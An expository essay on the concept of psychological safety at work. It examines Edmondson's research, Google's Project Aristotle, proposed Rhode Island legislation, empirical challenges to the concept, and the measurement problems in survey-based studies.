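# Critiques and misuses of psychological safety

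## What psychological safety means and how it became a management slogan

Psychological safety is a term from organizational psychology for the belief among members of a team that none of them will suffer for speaking up. Suppose a hospital nurse realizes that she has given a patient the wrong dose of a drug. Telling the nurse manager may help the patient and keep a colleague from making the same mistake, but it may also make her look incompetent. Her choice depends a good deal on how she expects the others to react, and that expectation can differ between two teams in the same hospital. Amy Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, quoted two nurses from one such hospital. One reasoned that the drugs were so toxic that errors had to be disclosed, and so "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager". The other, on a different team, said of making a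 mistake, "You get put on trial!"

Edmondson, a management scholar at Harvard, defined team psychological safety as a shared belief among members "that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking". An interpersonal risk is the chance that saying something to colleagues will make a person look incompetent or lead to rejection or punishment. Members mostly take the belief for granted and seldom discuss it. Because the belief must be shared, a team in which one member feels safe and six do not lacks psychological safety in this sense. Edmondson expected members' views to converge because they work under the same conditions and have seen how the team responds when someone admits a mistake.

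She distinguished psychological safety from permissiveness and constant good cheer. She also distinguished it from group cohesiveness, the degree to which members stick together, because close-knit groups can be bad at disagreement. The psychologist Irving Janis had made that failing famous as groupthink.

Trust is harder to separate from psychological safety. In the research Edmondson drew on, trust is a person's expectation that others will act in ways that favor her interests, held firmly enough that she is willing to be vulnerable to them. A nurse may trust one colleague completely and still say nothing at a ward meeting because eight other people are there. Psychological safety describes the climate of the whole group. On Edmondson's account, it includes trust and adds mutual respect, so that people are "comfortable being themselves". The founding paper thus included the idea of comfort,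 but applied it to people rather than their conversations. Edmondson also conceded that her data could not conclusively distinguish psychological safety from related concepts, especially trust.

To measure the belief, she asked team members how accurately seven statements described their team. In paraphrase:

1. The team often holds a mistake against the person who made it.
2. Members can bring up problems and difficult subjects.
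3. People on the team sometimes reject others for being different.
4. Taking a risk on this team is safe.
5. Asking teammates for help is difficult.
6. Nobody on the team would deliberately undermine my efforts.
7. My teammates value and use my particular skills.

Agreeing with statement 1, 3 or 5 lowers the score. Statements 6 and 7 are about goodwill and appreciation, so a nurse could agree with both and still keep quiet about the wrong dose.

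Edmondson argued that psychological safety improves a team's results indirectly, by making learning behavior more likely. Learning behavior is what a team does to find and correct problems, such as asking for feedback, discussing errors and experimenting. In her survey of 51 teams at an office-furniture maker, teams with more psychological safety tended to show more learning behavior, but this correlation does not establish whether either causes the other. She also expected the benefit of learning behavior to depend on the work. A team designing a new product has a lot to gain from asking for feedback, while a team on a machine-paced assembly line has little.

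### How the term left the journals

Edgar Schein and Warren Bennis used the phrase "psychological safety" in 1965, in a book on changing organizations through group methods, to describe what individuals need to feel secure and capable of change. More than thirty years later, Edmondson applied it to teams facing their own errors. It remained a specialist term for years afterward.

Google made psychological safety famous through Project Aristotle, its internal study of what makes a team effective. Google's *Understand team effectiveness* (2015) describes how researchers studied 180 teams, 115 in engineering and 65 in sales. They considered counting lines of code and bugs fixed, but Google's leaders came to think all such counts were flawed, since more bugs fixed also means more bugs written. The researchers settled on four measures: ratings by executives, ratings by team leads, ratings by team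 members, and sales against quota. They interviewed leaders, drew on more than 250 items from staff surveys, and ran over 35 statistical models on hundreds of variables. They looked for factors that mattered for several outcomes and several kinds of team, and that were consistently statistically significant. Psychological safety ranked first of the five factors they identified, ahead of dependability, structure and clarity, meaning, and impact. Team size, seniority and members' individual performance were not significantly linked to effectiveness, though Google warned that they might matter elsewhere.

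Google published an outline of its method and one effect size: executives rated people on teams with a stronger culture as effective twice as often. It did not publish the data, the specification or coefficients of any model, or the calculation behind the ranking. Anyone who tries hundreds of variables in dozens of models will find some significant results by chance. Requiring a factor to recur across outcomes gives some protection against this, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

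Even the wording of Google's headline result has changed. Google's page now says that teams with "a stronger team culture" keep their people longer and bring in more revenue. In *Effective Engineering Teams*, the software engineer Addy Osmani preserves an earlier wording that attributes the same advantages to teams with "higher psychological safety", which is a different variable. An editor's note presents the page as a preserved record of the findings, but the page doesn't explain the change.

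Most people learned of the study from Charles Duhigg's 2016 article in the New York Times. In *Amy Edmondson’s Psychological Safety Principles Every Leader Needs*, Ransom recounts Edmondson telling a conference audience that she opened the paper one Sunday and found her concept at the top of Google's list. The World Economic Forum's *Google's secret to building a better team* (2016) retold one of the article's most widely repeated scenes, in which a Google manager, Matt Sakaguchi, took his team off-site and told them about his cancer diagnosis. After a silence, his colleagues began to share personal stories. The scene is moving, but it differs from the example of the nurse and the wrong dose because nobody in it admits an error or contradicts a colleague. *Team dynamics*, on Google's marketing site Think with Google, also emphasizes openness, describing psychological safety as risk-taking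 and "being comfortable with vulnerability" before it mentions mistakes and questions.

Edmondson's book for managers followed in 2018. Lean Blog's *Interview with Amy C. Edmondson On Psychological Safety And “The Fearless Organization”* (2020) gives its full title as *The Fearless Organization: Creating Psychological Safety in the Workplace for Learning, Innovation, and Growth*. The subtitle leaves out the conditions that the 1999 paper had attached to the link between learning behavior and performance.

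Google built a team survey with a follow-up discussion, and in a post that a Michigan state agency later reissued, it reported that more than 3,000 employees in 300 teams had used it within a year. Teams that took up a new habit, such as opening each meeting with a risk someone had taken the week before, raised their psychological safety ratings by 6%. That is a modest gain, and it reflects answers to a questionnaire, not the quality of anyone's work. Organizations outside Google made bolder claims. On its page *Google Project Aristotle and Psychological Safety*, the training firm LeaderFactor tells prospective clients that the study found psychological safety to be "the #1 driver of team success". The Royal Australian Air Force summarized the study for its own people by saying that safety "led to" more productive conversations and innovative solutions. That is a causal claim, which a ranking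 of associations cannot support. Google had encouraged this reading by describing its models as a search for the inputs that "actually impacted" effectiveness.

Admirers as well as skeptics became uneasy about the emphasis on psychological safety. Batista had made *The Fearless Organization* the first book he recommended in his newsletter, but in *safety is a resource not a destination* (2021) he worried that the new emphasis was having "inadvertent and counter-productive consequences", partly because people misunderstood the term. Edmondson came to a similar view. In *What People Get Wrong About Psychological Safety* (2025), she and Michaela Kerrissey, a management scholar at Harvard's school of public health, listed six common misreadings. They wrote that the once obscure term now had consultants, training companies and thousands of articles devoted to it.

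Edmondson and Kerrissey also disclosed consulting ties. According to Psych Safety's *What People Get Wrong About Psychological Safety*, a summary for practitioners, Edmondson has done paid consulting for Google and Microsoft, and Kerrissey for Google. The article uses examples from both companies, including the "failure parties" at Microsoft Western Europe. These ties give the two scholars a financial interest in the concept's reputation, which is a reason to treat flattering stories about their clients only as illustrations. The ties do not show that any finding is wrong, and they have no evident bearing on the 1999 study, for which Edmondson acknowledged funding from Harvard Business School. Scholars who consult should disclose it, but disclosure does not replace results from researchers with no financial interest in the concept.

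### A belief, a perk, a product and a legal right

The term "psychological safety" now refers to several different things, which is a stronger criticism than the common complaint that it has become a buzzword. Careless use of a popular term does not refute the research. Edmondson used the term for a belief that a team either holds or does not. People now also use it for a policy that an employer can adopt or a course that a vendor can sell. Some employees have taken it to mean a perk. Psych Safety relates that when Google laid off staff in 2023, some of those who objected called the layoffs a breach of psychological safety. Edmondson and Kerrissey replied that the employee who stood up at a company meeting and criticized the layoffs to senior leaders was showing what the term really means.

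This drift matters because evidence about one meaning of psychological safety does not support claims about another. A correlation between a team's beliefs and its learning behavior is not evidence that a course or policy works. A manager who buys the course because "Google found" something about the belief is relying on evidence that doesn't show whether the course works. This objection applies to much of what people do with the concept rather than to the concept itself.

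The term has spread as far as proposed legislation. As introduced in February, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Workplace Psychological Safety Act* (2024) would have given every employee the right to a workplace "free from all forms of psychological abuse". It defined such abuse to include mistreatment that has the effect of "hurting, weakening, confusing, or frightening a person mentally or emotionally". Employers would have had to write policies, train managers and run an anonymous climate survey every year. Employees could have sued for their actual damages or $5,000 per violation, whichever was greater. The bill defined bullying, "mobbing" and a toxic work environment, but not psychological safety. The Rhode Island General Assembly (2024) recorded that senators passed an amended version by 36 votes to 1 on April 30. Two weeks later, representatives filed a House version of the *Workplace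 Psychological Safety Act* (2024), which defined a psychologically safe work environment as "a work environment free of psychological abuse".

Edmondson's definition describes what team members believe will happen if they speak up, whereas the House bill describes how people behave and makes the absence of bad behavior something an employer owes to each employee. A workplace could fully meet the bill's standard while the nurse still hid the wrong dose, because people can fear looking incompetent even when no one abuses them.

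Edmondson and Kerrissey cited the act as an example of the mistaken belief that psychological safety is a policy. *Debunking misconceptions about workplace psychological safety*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, reports their argument that ordering people to have it "or else" will not produce it. They are surely right that the belief is mistaken, but it is less clear that the bill's sponsors held it. In the General Assembly's *Senate approves Ciccone’s Workplace Psychological Safety Act* (2024), the lead sponsor, Senator Frank Ciccone, said he had been introducing similar legislation "for many years". One earlier version was the *Dignity at Work Act* (2022). Most likely, a long campaign against bullying was given a fashionable name, though nothing in the bills explains the choice.

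The 2024 bill died in the House. The text of the *Workplace Psychological Safety Act* (2025) that the Senate passed the next year was narrower, and the *Workplace Psychological Safety Act* (2026) before the House kept almost the same wording. Both cover only bullying that is "severe or pervasive". Neither defines psychological safety, although both state that their purpose is to ensure it, so Edmondson and Kerrissey's criticism fits them better than it fits the 2024 text. Both also come closer to Edmondson in one respect, because they list "retaliation for speaking up" among the examples of bullying and exempt disagreement and constructive feedback that fall short of the severe-or-pervasive standard.

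Despite the exemption, the ACLU of Rhode Island objected in its *Testimony on 26-S 2502 Relating to Workplace Psychological Safety Act* (2026) that terms such as "persistent hypercriticism" were too vague to carry legal penalties and could reach protected speech. It read the bill as penalizing employers for failing to provide a workplace "that is never difficult or uncomfortable". The Rhode Island Senate (2026) passed the bill 34 to 2 on May 28, but the House again did not pass it before the session ended on June 11, according to the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026).

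## Niceness, comfort and the reply from high standards

Many managers object to psychological safety itself much as the ACLU objected to the Rhode Island bill. They suspect that on a safe team everyone is nice and nobody hears that the work is bad. Edmondson and Kerrissey put niceness first among their six misconceptions. A digest for educators, *Six Misconceptions About Psychological Safety* (2025), lists the other five: that psychological safety means getting your way, that it means job security, that it undermines performance, that an employer can mandate it, and that it has to come from the top. To counter the last, Psych Safety relates Edmondson and Kerrissey's example of a retail executive who made his own team safer by slowing down its meetings, without waiting for the rest of the company.

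Suppose an engineer shows a pump design to five colleagues, who find a dozen faults in an hour and soften none of them. She leaves embarrassed. Edmondson's 1999 paper describes confidence that the team "will not embarrass, reject, or punish someone for speaking up". Her embarrassment is consistent with that description, because her colleagues criticized the pump and did not punish her for showing it to them. A fair test is whether she would bring them her next drawing half finished. Edmondson, in *The Fearless Organization*, describes similar rules at the film studio Pixar, where feedback must be constructive and about the project, and the filmmaker must not take it personally. That last rule is hard to follow, and a reviewer who has gone too far could use it as an excuse.

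A friendly team in which nobody objects may not be psychologically safe. Nicole, a consultant in the Netherlands, told Edmondson and Kerrissey that her clients kept citing the absence of arguments as proof of psychological safety, but she took it as a warning. Halvorsen (2026), in *Years together don't make speaking up easier*, describes a Monday meeting where everyone nods along with the boss and voices their doubts afterwards by the coffee machine. Silence in a meeting may also mean that people agree, so an observer would have to know what they say afterwards to tell the difference.

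Edmondson and Kerrissey use the Kennedy administration as their historical example. In 1961 some of the president's experts had grave doubts about sending a brigade of Cuban exiles to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs, but kept quiet for fear of seeming unsupportive. After the invasion ended in disaster, Kennedy insisted on a structured process to ensure candor and rigorous debate, and his administration handled the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 much better. The contrast illustrates the harm agreeable silence can do, but the two decisions differed in too many other ways to establish that candor made the difference. The example also fits poorly with the claim that nobody can mandate psychological safety, because Kennedy mandated a procedure that made objecting part of the job. His advisers may have felt no safer in 1962 and simply had less choice about whether to object.

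A team can be psychologically safe and still overrule a member after hearing her objection. A healthcare executive told Edmondson and Kerrissey that he felt psychologically unsafe because a colleague had not supported his idea in a meeting. They rightly rejected this complaint, since requiring the colleague to support him would have taken away the colleague's freedom to disagree. However, someone whose team has overruled her nine times may stop objecting because it seems pointless, even if she fears no one. The team then loses the same information it would lose if she were afraid, but making it safer to speak would not bring that information back.

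Layoffs are the hardest case. Edmondson's 2018 book already said that people in a psychologically safe workplace might lose their jobs because their industry changes, or even because they are not good enough at the work. So Google's 2023 layoffs, which cut 12,000 jobs, did not break a promise of psychological safety. An employee criticized the layoffs at a company meeting, but this is weaker evidence of safety than Edmondson and Kerrissey suggested, because it shows only that one person felt able to speak up, and others at the meeting may not have.

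Job security may also help people feel safe to speak. Psych Safety's *The Field Guide to Psychological Safety* reports a survey in which 81.5% of respondents felt less safe raising concerns during restructuring, redundancies or budget cuts. It also reports a pilot study in which stronger employment protections correlated with more confidence in giving the boss bad news, at 0.63. These are surveys by a training firm and cannot establish cause, but the direction is what one would expect, since employees who don't know who will decide the next redundancies have good reason not to annoy anyone.

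### How far the concept invites the confusion

Some of the confusion comes from Edmondson's own wording rather than the term's popularity. Like the 1999 paper, the 2018 book used the language of comfort, broadly defining psychological safety as a climate in which people are "comfortable expressing and being themselves". Later in the book, Edmondson wrote that it "is not about becoming 'comfortable' at work". A careful reader can reconcile the two statements, but a busy manager may understandably not try to.

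The questionnaire is ambiguous in the same way, since three of its seven statements measure acceptance or goodwill rather than candor. People who equate psychological safety with niceness misread the definition, but their reading fits those three statements. The correlations between statements, which Edmondson printed in an appendix, suggest that acceptance and candor are only loosely related. The highest, .56, was between the statement that members can bring up problems and the statement that taking a risk is safe. The lowest, .28, was between the statement about bringing up problems and the one about rejecting people for being different. Squaring these correlations shows that the first pair of answers shares about 31% of its variation and the second about 8%. Answers to single questions are noisy, so these figures are only rough evidence. Still, a team's score could rise because its members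 feel better liked, even if they remain as reluctant as before to report a wrong dose.

### The argument from fear

Critics have a more serious argument, which does not depend on confusing safety with niceness:

1. Psychological safety removes fear of consequences.
2. Fear of consequences sustains effort.
3. Therefore, more psychological safety lowers performance.

Edmondson replies that "consequences" covers two things. Psychological safety removes the fear of suffering for what one says but leaves in place the consequences of doing the job badly. "It doesn't mean freedom to not do my job correctly," she says in the NeuroLeadership Institute's *Psychological Safety and Accountability*, a write-up of her conversation with the institute's head, David Rock. A nurse can be confident that nobody will humiliate her for reporting an error and equally confident that persistent carelessness will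 cost her the job. The fear that sustains her effort is then still there, so the conclusion does not follow.

This is right as a point of definition, and the best-known critic, Wharton management professor Peter Cappelli, accepts it. He told Thier (2023), in *If you make your employees feel too comfortable, they just won't work*, that psychological safety "doesn't mean there aren't consequences". But he doubts that people can separate the two fears. He asked Knowledge at Wharton whether anyone could feel psychologically safe after getting a deservedly bad appraisal from the boss.

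The fear of speaking up and the fear of being judged for poor work are hardest to separate when people report their own mistakes, which is the case that made the concept attractive. A nurse who reports that she gave a wrong dose is both speaking up and supplying evidence of poor work. If the hospital counts the error against her at her next appraisal, it can truthfully say that it is judging her work, but she will still learn to keep quiet. Edmondson's questionnaire does not separate the two fears either. Its first statement is about whether the team holds mistakes against people. A team that is strict about careless work may well answer yes, which lowers its psychological safety score. Holding people accountable can therefore somewhat reduce measured safety, although the two are independent in the theory.

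Edmondson also disputes the second premise. She allows that fear might make sense as a motivator where the work is straightforward and the worker is unlikely to run into problems or have ideas for improving it. For other kinds of work, she argues, fear mostly creates "the illusion that goals are being achieved". Her example is Wells Fargo, where staff opened accounts without customers' consent to meet sales targets. The bank fired more than 5,300 people for ethics violations between 2011 and 2016 but did not change the targets. The case shows that frightened people may work hard at the wrong thing. But Edmondson chose it knowing how it ended, so it does not show how often fear backfires.

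Her positive view takes the form of a grid, with psychological safety on one side and accountability on the other:

| | Low accountability | High accountability |
|---|---|---|
| **Low psychological safety** | Apathy zone: people do the minimum | Anxiety zone: people care about the work but hide their concerns |
| **High psychological safety** | Comfort zone: people speak freely but do not take ownership of results | Learning or high-performance zone: people voice concerns and learn from mistakes |

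On this view, the slack, cheerful teams that critics point to are in the comfort zone, and the remedy is to raise accountability and keep psychological safety as it is.

The problem is that the meaning of accountability shifts. In the 2018 book, the second dimension was "performance standards", which a manager can set. In the conversation with Rock, Edmondson defined accountability as "psychological ownership", an inner commitment to do everything one can to uphold excellence. It is unsurprising that a team usually does well when its members speak freely and are all committed to excellence.

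Rock went further and said that "proper psychological safety" cannot exist without accountability. If so, the grid's comfort zone is empty. Psych Safety's *Can a Team Be Too Safe?* argues that a team cannot, because contrary studies confuse low standards with high psychological safety, which in its view requires both safety and accountability. No evidence could count against this reply, because whenever a comfortable team does badly, the reply's defenders can say that the team's standards were low and that it was never really safe.

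Edmondson's grid predicts that where accountability is high, teams with more psychological safety will perform better. Researchers can test this prediction, and could find it false, if they measure psychological safety and accountability separately.

### A test in 545 schools

Higgins, Dobrow and colleagues (2022), in *When is psychological safety helpful in organizations?*, estimated psychological safety and felt accountability in each of 545 New York City public schools, using more than 170,000 survey responses from teachers over three years. Felt accountability meant how strongly teachers reported being answerable for their work. The outcome was whether the school made Adequate Yearly Progress, a pass-or-fail federal target based on test results.

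The results did not fit the grid well. Schools with more psychological safety were less likely to meet the target, while those with more felt accountability were more likely to. The best combination over time was relatively low psychological safety with relatively high felt accountability, which is Edmondson's anxiety zone. Higgins and colleagues had not expected this. Psych Safety's *When Is Psychological Safety Helpful in Organizations?*, a summary for practitioners, says they suggest that without accountability a comfortable school may become a "complaining zone", where teachers talk freely about things that do not help the work. That could explain why psychological safety fails on its own, but not why schools high on both did worse than schools with high accountability and less safety.

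The summary's most important objection is that the "low" condition was 2.6 on a four-point scale, which is slightly above the middle if the points run from 1 to 4. The finding therefore concerns schools with moderate and high psychological safety, and does not support running a school by fear. The summary also objects that teachers work mostly alone, so candor among colleagues can improve less of their work, and that a school-wide average is not the same as a belief shared by a small team.

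Psych Safety adds that the theory never set out to predict test results. This is a fair defense of the 1999 paper, which tied the benefits to learning behavior and expected them to vary with the task. It does not help anyone who sells psychological safety as a driver of performance, since test results are a large part of a school's performance. Teachers' isolation in their classrooms does not explain the whole result either. If teachers depend on one another too little for psychological safety to matter, it should have no relationship with performance, but Higgins and colleagues found a negative one. Perhaps demanding principals both raised test scores and made teachers warier. The study did not assign climates to schools at random, so its data cannot rule out that explanation.

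### Whether safe people slack off

The second premise of the argument from fear is about effort. Deng, Leung and colleagues (2019) examined it in *Slacking Off in Comfort*, using a survey and an experiment in China. In the survey, groups with more psychological safety had less fear of failure, which was associated with more speaking up and learning behavior. They also had less work motivation, which was associated with less of both. According to Psych Safety's summary of the paper, also titled *Slacking Off in Comfort*, the survey covered 347 employees in 80 groups, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Psychological safety's correlations with speaking up (.03) and learning behavior (.10) were not statistically significant.

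The measure of motivation was poor because it used statements about time commitment, such as "I'm always the first to arrive and the last to leave", and people also stay late out of fear.

In the experiment, Deng and colleagues put 288 students into 96 groups of three and gave them a creative task. In groups with an individualist outlook, psychological safety lowered motivation, the number of ideas and the time spent on them. In groups with a collectivist outlook, it reduced fear of failure and made the ideas more original. To make groups feel unsafe, the researchers had members monitor one another. After a practice round, each of these groups also chose its worst performer, criticized that person and sent them out. Students in these groups therefore had reason to fear speaking but were also answerable for their output, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of fear and accountability.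 The researchers blame the slacking on reduced accountability, but they did not measure it. A newer paper, Cangiano's *How safe is too safe?* (2026), also proposes a dual-pathway framework for the "dark side" of psychological safety.

### Whether high safety harms routine work

Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli (2023), in *The limits of psychological safety*, make the broadest empirical case that a team can have too much psychological safety. They argue that moderate levels help routine work but high levels harm it, by drawing attention to novel tasks and encouraging people to experiment where they should follow the standard method. Edmondson had similarly written in 1999 that learning behavior takes time and may detract from performance in highly repetitive work.

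Eldor and colleagues report five studies. Supervisors rated 474 employees at 11 knowledge-based companies, 365 employees in a biomedical start-up setting and 82 units of a high-tech company. Ratings of 301 hospital nurses came from appraisals. The last study followed 229 shops in a retail chain over four years, using revenue per hour and secret shoppers' scores for service. Across the five studies, the researchers report that performance improved with moderate psychological safety and declined at high levels. They also report that collective accountability, a group's shared experience of being answerable for what it does, could offset the decline.

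Much depends on what counts as routine. Eldor and colleagues cite job-analysis data in which innovation was among the five main requirements of only 20 of 923 occupations, and infer that most tasks in most jobs are probably routine. The inference is weak, because work can be full of surprises without requiring innovation. Cappelli is right that nobody wants a nurse trying out new ways to administer medicine, but psychological safety matters when she has already given the wrong dose and must decide whether to tell anyone. A rating of how well she performs her standard duties may not reflect that decision at all.

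Tom Geraghty, who runs Psych Safety, has criticized the paper since it appeared. His firm sells training in psychological safety, so he has a commercial reason to want the paper to be wrong. Geraghty, in *Nonlinear PS & Performance*, argues that it confuses psychological safety with low standards and conflict avoidance. His statistical objections are more interesting. A common way to look for a rise followed by a fall is to fit the equation

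performance = *a* + *bS* + *cS*²

where *S* is psychological safety. The slope of this curve is *b* + 2*cS*, so performance can rise and then fall only if *c*, the coefficient on the squared term, is negative. According to Psych Safety's *The Limits of Psychological Safety*, *c* was positive for six of the paper's seven outcomes. A curve with a positive *c* bends upward.

The paper's main evidence for a decline comes from a more flexible technique, kernel regularized least squares, which estimates the slope at each level of psychological safety without assuming the shape of the curve. Geraghty objects that in the three studies that give a percentile, the slope turns negative only at the 97th percentile or above. Even in the largest sample of employees, the top 3% is about 14 people. The technique also pulls its estimates toward the sample average where data are sparse, so a fitted curve that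 has climbed above the average can turn down at the high end even if performance does not. The paper reports no statistical test of the downturn.

Thier's article in Fortune put the turning point for the 474 knowledge workers much lower, at the 80th percentile. Another version of Psych Safety's summary gave a range from the 80th to the 97th. Both numbers could be right if performance rises more slowly above the 80th percentile and starts to fall only near the 97th. A turning point at the 80th percentile would mean that a fifth of employees have more psychological safety than is best for their performance, compared with about 3% if it is at the 97th.

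Anyone with the paper can check the signs and percentiles, so Geraghty's commercial interest gives little reason to distrust him about those. If he has reported them correctly, the paper does not establish that performance falls at high psychological safety. He concedes that it does not rule this out either. Rerunning the analysis would settle more, but when Psych Safety checked on November 15, 2026, the online project listed in the paper for its data contained no data files.

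The shop results are harder to explain away, and Geraghty calls that study the strongest of the five. Its outcomes did not come from the employees or their supervisors. In shops with low accountability, more psychological safety went with worse service and lower revenue per hour. This was a decline rather than a rise followed by a fall, and all the shops belonged to one chain. The statistical support is also thin. Only one of the four outcomes in the studies that measured accountability showed the predicted pattern at the usual 5% significance level, so at most one of the two shop outcomes did. Even so, the result should bother defenders of the grid. The grid implies that a comfortable team will not excel, but it gives no reason to expect that team to do worse than an apathetic one. Edmondson's concession about fear and straightforward work fits the shop results better.

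Writing for managers in 2024, Cappelli and Eldor suggested that avoiding very high psychological safety may be simpler than maintaining strong accountability. To follow that advice, a manager would have to know that her team was near the top of the scale, and then make people somewhat more afraid to speak without making them hide errors. The evidence from the schools and shops does not show that anyone can do this. Cappelli's milder advice is that companies should stop pressing managers to maximize psychological safety, because "good enough is good enough". That is much easier to accept, since it requires only that the gains from psychological safety level off.

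## What the surveys measure: shared sources and team averages

Most estimates of the size of the gains from psychological safety come from questionnaires. Edmondson's 1999 study is useful for judging these estimates because she asked two sets of people about the same teams and reported both results.

She ran the study at a single furniture maker with about 5,000 employees. The 427 members who took part, about eight from each of 51 teams, rated their team's psychological safety, learning behavior and performance in one questionnaire. As outside observers, 135 managers who received the teams' work, two or three per team, filled in a separate survey about the teams' learning behavior and performance. Most of the teams were ordinary departmental teams, but the sample also included self-managed, product development and project teams.

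### How a shared source inflates a correlation

The observers guard against common-method bias, a false or inflated link between two things that arises when researchers measure both in the same way, often by asking the same people. Suppose psychological safety and performance are unrelated at some company. An engineer fills in the survey the day after a pay raise. She is in a good mood, so she rates both the safety of taking risks on her team and the quality of its work a point higher than she otherwise would. A colleague who has quarreled with his boss rates both lower. Across several hundred such people, high safety scores will go with high performance scores only because both reflect the respondent's mood.

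A general liking for the team has the same effect and lasts longer than a mood. People's theories about teams also have this effect, since someone who believes that good teams are open may infer that her successful team is open. Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues (2023), in *Common Method Bias*, list all of these among the sources of the problem. Averaging a whole team's answers cancels some private moods, since one person's good mood after a raise offsets another's bad mood after a quarrel, but it does not cancel a mood that the team shares, such as good spirits after a strong quarter.

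Answering style also affects scores, because some people agree with almost any statement. Edmondson mixed favorable and unfavorable statements to limit this. Someone who fully agreed with every statement would score the team slightly above the midpoint for safety and very low for performance, because four of the five performance statements describe complaints, errors or decline. The effects of mood and liking are harder to remove through survey design, since a happy respondent will reject unfavorable statements as readily as she accepts favorable ones.

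Edmondson's correlations show how much depends on who does the rating. The safety scores always come from members:

| Correlation of psychological safety with | Rated by members | Rated by observers |
|---|---|---|
| Team performance | .72 | .47 |
| Learning behavior | .80 | .60 |

When observers do the rating, the shared variation (the correlation squared) falls from about 52% to 22% for performance and from 64% to 36% for learning behavior.

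Bias may not account for the whole difference, because observers and members also see different things. Observers see the finished brochure or chair, but may never see the meeting at which someone admitted a mistake. Each team also had fewer than three observers, so one odd rating could shift a team's average a good deal, and such noise lowers correlations.

A rough correction is to divide the correlation by the square root of the observers' reliability, the share of variation in their averages that reflects real differences between teams. Edmondson's statistics imply a reliability of .66 or .41 for the performance ratings, depending on which of two inconsistent figures is right. The correction raises the correlation from .47 to about .58 or .73. Noise could therefore explain nearly half of the gap between .47 and .72, or all of it, though the second estimate is generous because the members'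 ratings contain noise too.

The observers also barely distinguished learning behavior from performance. Their ratings of the two correlated at .81, and many of their answers about learning correlated as strongly with their answers about performance as with one another. Edmondson recognized this overlap and avoided testing the relationship between the two within the observers' survey. The overlap also means that the .60 in the table may partly reflect the observers' general good opinion of safe teams. Observers' and members' ratings of team performance correlated at only .36.

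Still, the members' moods can hardly have produced the correlation of .47, because other people rated performance. Edmondson used those ratings for her main tests of performance, which made her study stronger than one that relied on members' answers alone.

### Harman's test and better remedies

Edmondson also ran Harman's one-factor test, which uses factor analysis to look for a few underlying factors behind the answers to many survey questions. If one factor dominates, usually by accounting for more than half of the variation, the researcher suspects that the method of measurement is driving the answers. The survey passes if several factors appear. Edmondson found six factors in the part of the survey that included psychological safety and three in the part on outcomes, and concluded that common-method bias was not excessive.

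This test is very easy to pass. Even a survey made up only of Edmondson's seven safety statements, which are supposed to measure one thing, would pass, because the correlations she printed imply that a single factor would account for only about 48% of the variation in the answers, below the 50% threshold. Edmondson also tested the two parts of her survey separately, so she never analyzed the safety statements together with the performance statements, the pair most in question. She did analyze the safety and learning statements together, and they formed two clearly separate factors. That is evidence that members distinguished the two ideas, but a good mood can still raise the scores for both.

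Podsakoff and colleagues advise against using Harman's test in any situation. Moderate bias can inflate correlations without creating a dominant factor, and a strong real relationship can create one even when there is no bias. The 50% threshold is arbitrary, and the test does not remove bias. Edmondson wrote that such bias remained a concern, particularly for her findings about what makes teams safe, because all the measures in those analyses came from the members' survey.

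The better remedies change how researchers collect the data, and the most effective is to get the two measures from different people or from records. Podsakoff and colleagues compared 233 correlations from 59 meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. When both measures were of desirable things, as safety and performance are, correlations from a single source averaged 1.65 times those from different sources. Edmondson's ratios were 1.53 for performance and 1.33 for learning behavior, so the correlations based only on her team members' answers were, if anything, a little less inflated than usual.

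Another remedy, which helps less, is to leave time between the two measurements. Correlations between desirable things measured at the same time were on average 1.21 times as large as those between desirable things measured at different times. A gap of three weeks to a month can make an appreciable difference, but a gap of an hour does not. Researchers can also split each team at random, asking half of the members about safety and the other half about performance. One person's mood then can't affect both scores, though a mood shared by the whole team still can. Splitting the team also means that each average is based on fewer people.

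All of these remedies still rely on some self-report. Only the members know whether they are afraid to speak, so researchers have to start by asking them to measure psychological safety, whereas they can usually measure performance from other sources.

### What changes when the design changes

Few researchers had taken these precautions when *Psychological Safety* (Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues, 2017) pooled 136 samples covering more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. Only 13% of the correlations paired measures from different sources, and 35% paired measures taken at different times. Correlations were 27% higher when researchers took both measures from the same source at the same time than when they separated both source and time. The correlations that remained under the stricter designs were still moderate in size and statistically significant. Frazier and colleagues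 called common-method bias a major concern but concluded that it did not fully explain the relationships.

They found that psychological safety correlated with individual performance at .40 when the measure was subjective, such as a supervisor's rating, and at .07 when it was objective, such as results on a course. Psychological safety therefore shared 16% of its variance with the subjective measures and about half of 1% with the objective ones. A critic could reasonably ask whether it improves people's work or only how others rate that work.

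The figure of .07 is a weak basis for dismissing the link, however. Objective measures can miss much of what matters in a job, and a course grade may have little to do with whether classmates speak up. Frazier and colleagues also ran a regression that compared designs while holding features such as source and timing constant. If the coding note beneath it is right, the difference between objective and subjective measures has the opposite sign in that regression, though this may be a misprint. For groups, they found no significant difference between the two kinds of measure.

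Among studies of individuals, the correlation with performance was also higher in published work (.54) than in unpublished work (.19). This gap suggests that weak results are less likely to reach a journal, a problem that better questionnaires would not fix. Anyone who reads only the published studies will probably overestimate how strongly psychological safety is related to performance.

Work on the questionnaires has been just as narrow. Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety*, examined 217 studies with data from about 504,000 people. According to Psych Safety's summary, all of them relied on self-report and none observed behavior. More than half of the samples used Edmondson's scale, and Liu and colleagues rated the evidence for it the least rigorous of the five named scales they compared. Their search ended in October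 2021, so the review does not cover later improvements.

They did find adequate internal consistency, meaning that people who agree with one statement on a scale tend to agree with the others. But a good mood or a liking for the team also makes answers consistent. They found very little evidence on whether people give similar answers when asked again, or whether scores predict anything outside the questionnaire. A low rating for rigor means that researchers have done little of this checking, not that they

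checked and found the scale invalid.

### What a team's average conceals

Psychological safety is a property of a team, but each member answers the questionnaire individually. Researchers usually average the members' scores to get a team score. Even if everyone answers honestly, this is reasonable only if the members broadly agree.

The usual check is the intraclass correlation, or ICC, the share of the variation in answers that lies between teams rather than among members of the same team:

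ICC = variation between teams / (variation between teams + variation within teams)

An ICC of 0 would mean that knowing someone's team doesn't help predict her answer, and an ICC of 1 would mean that teammates always give identical answers. In 1999, Edmondson found an ICC of .39 for psychological safety, so about 39% of the variation lay between teams and 61% within them. That is a good deal of disagreement for a shared belief, but the ICC was far above the .03 she found for people's inner motivation to do their jobs well, which she expected to vary from person to person regardless of team.

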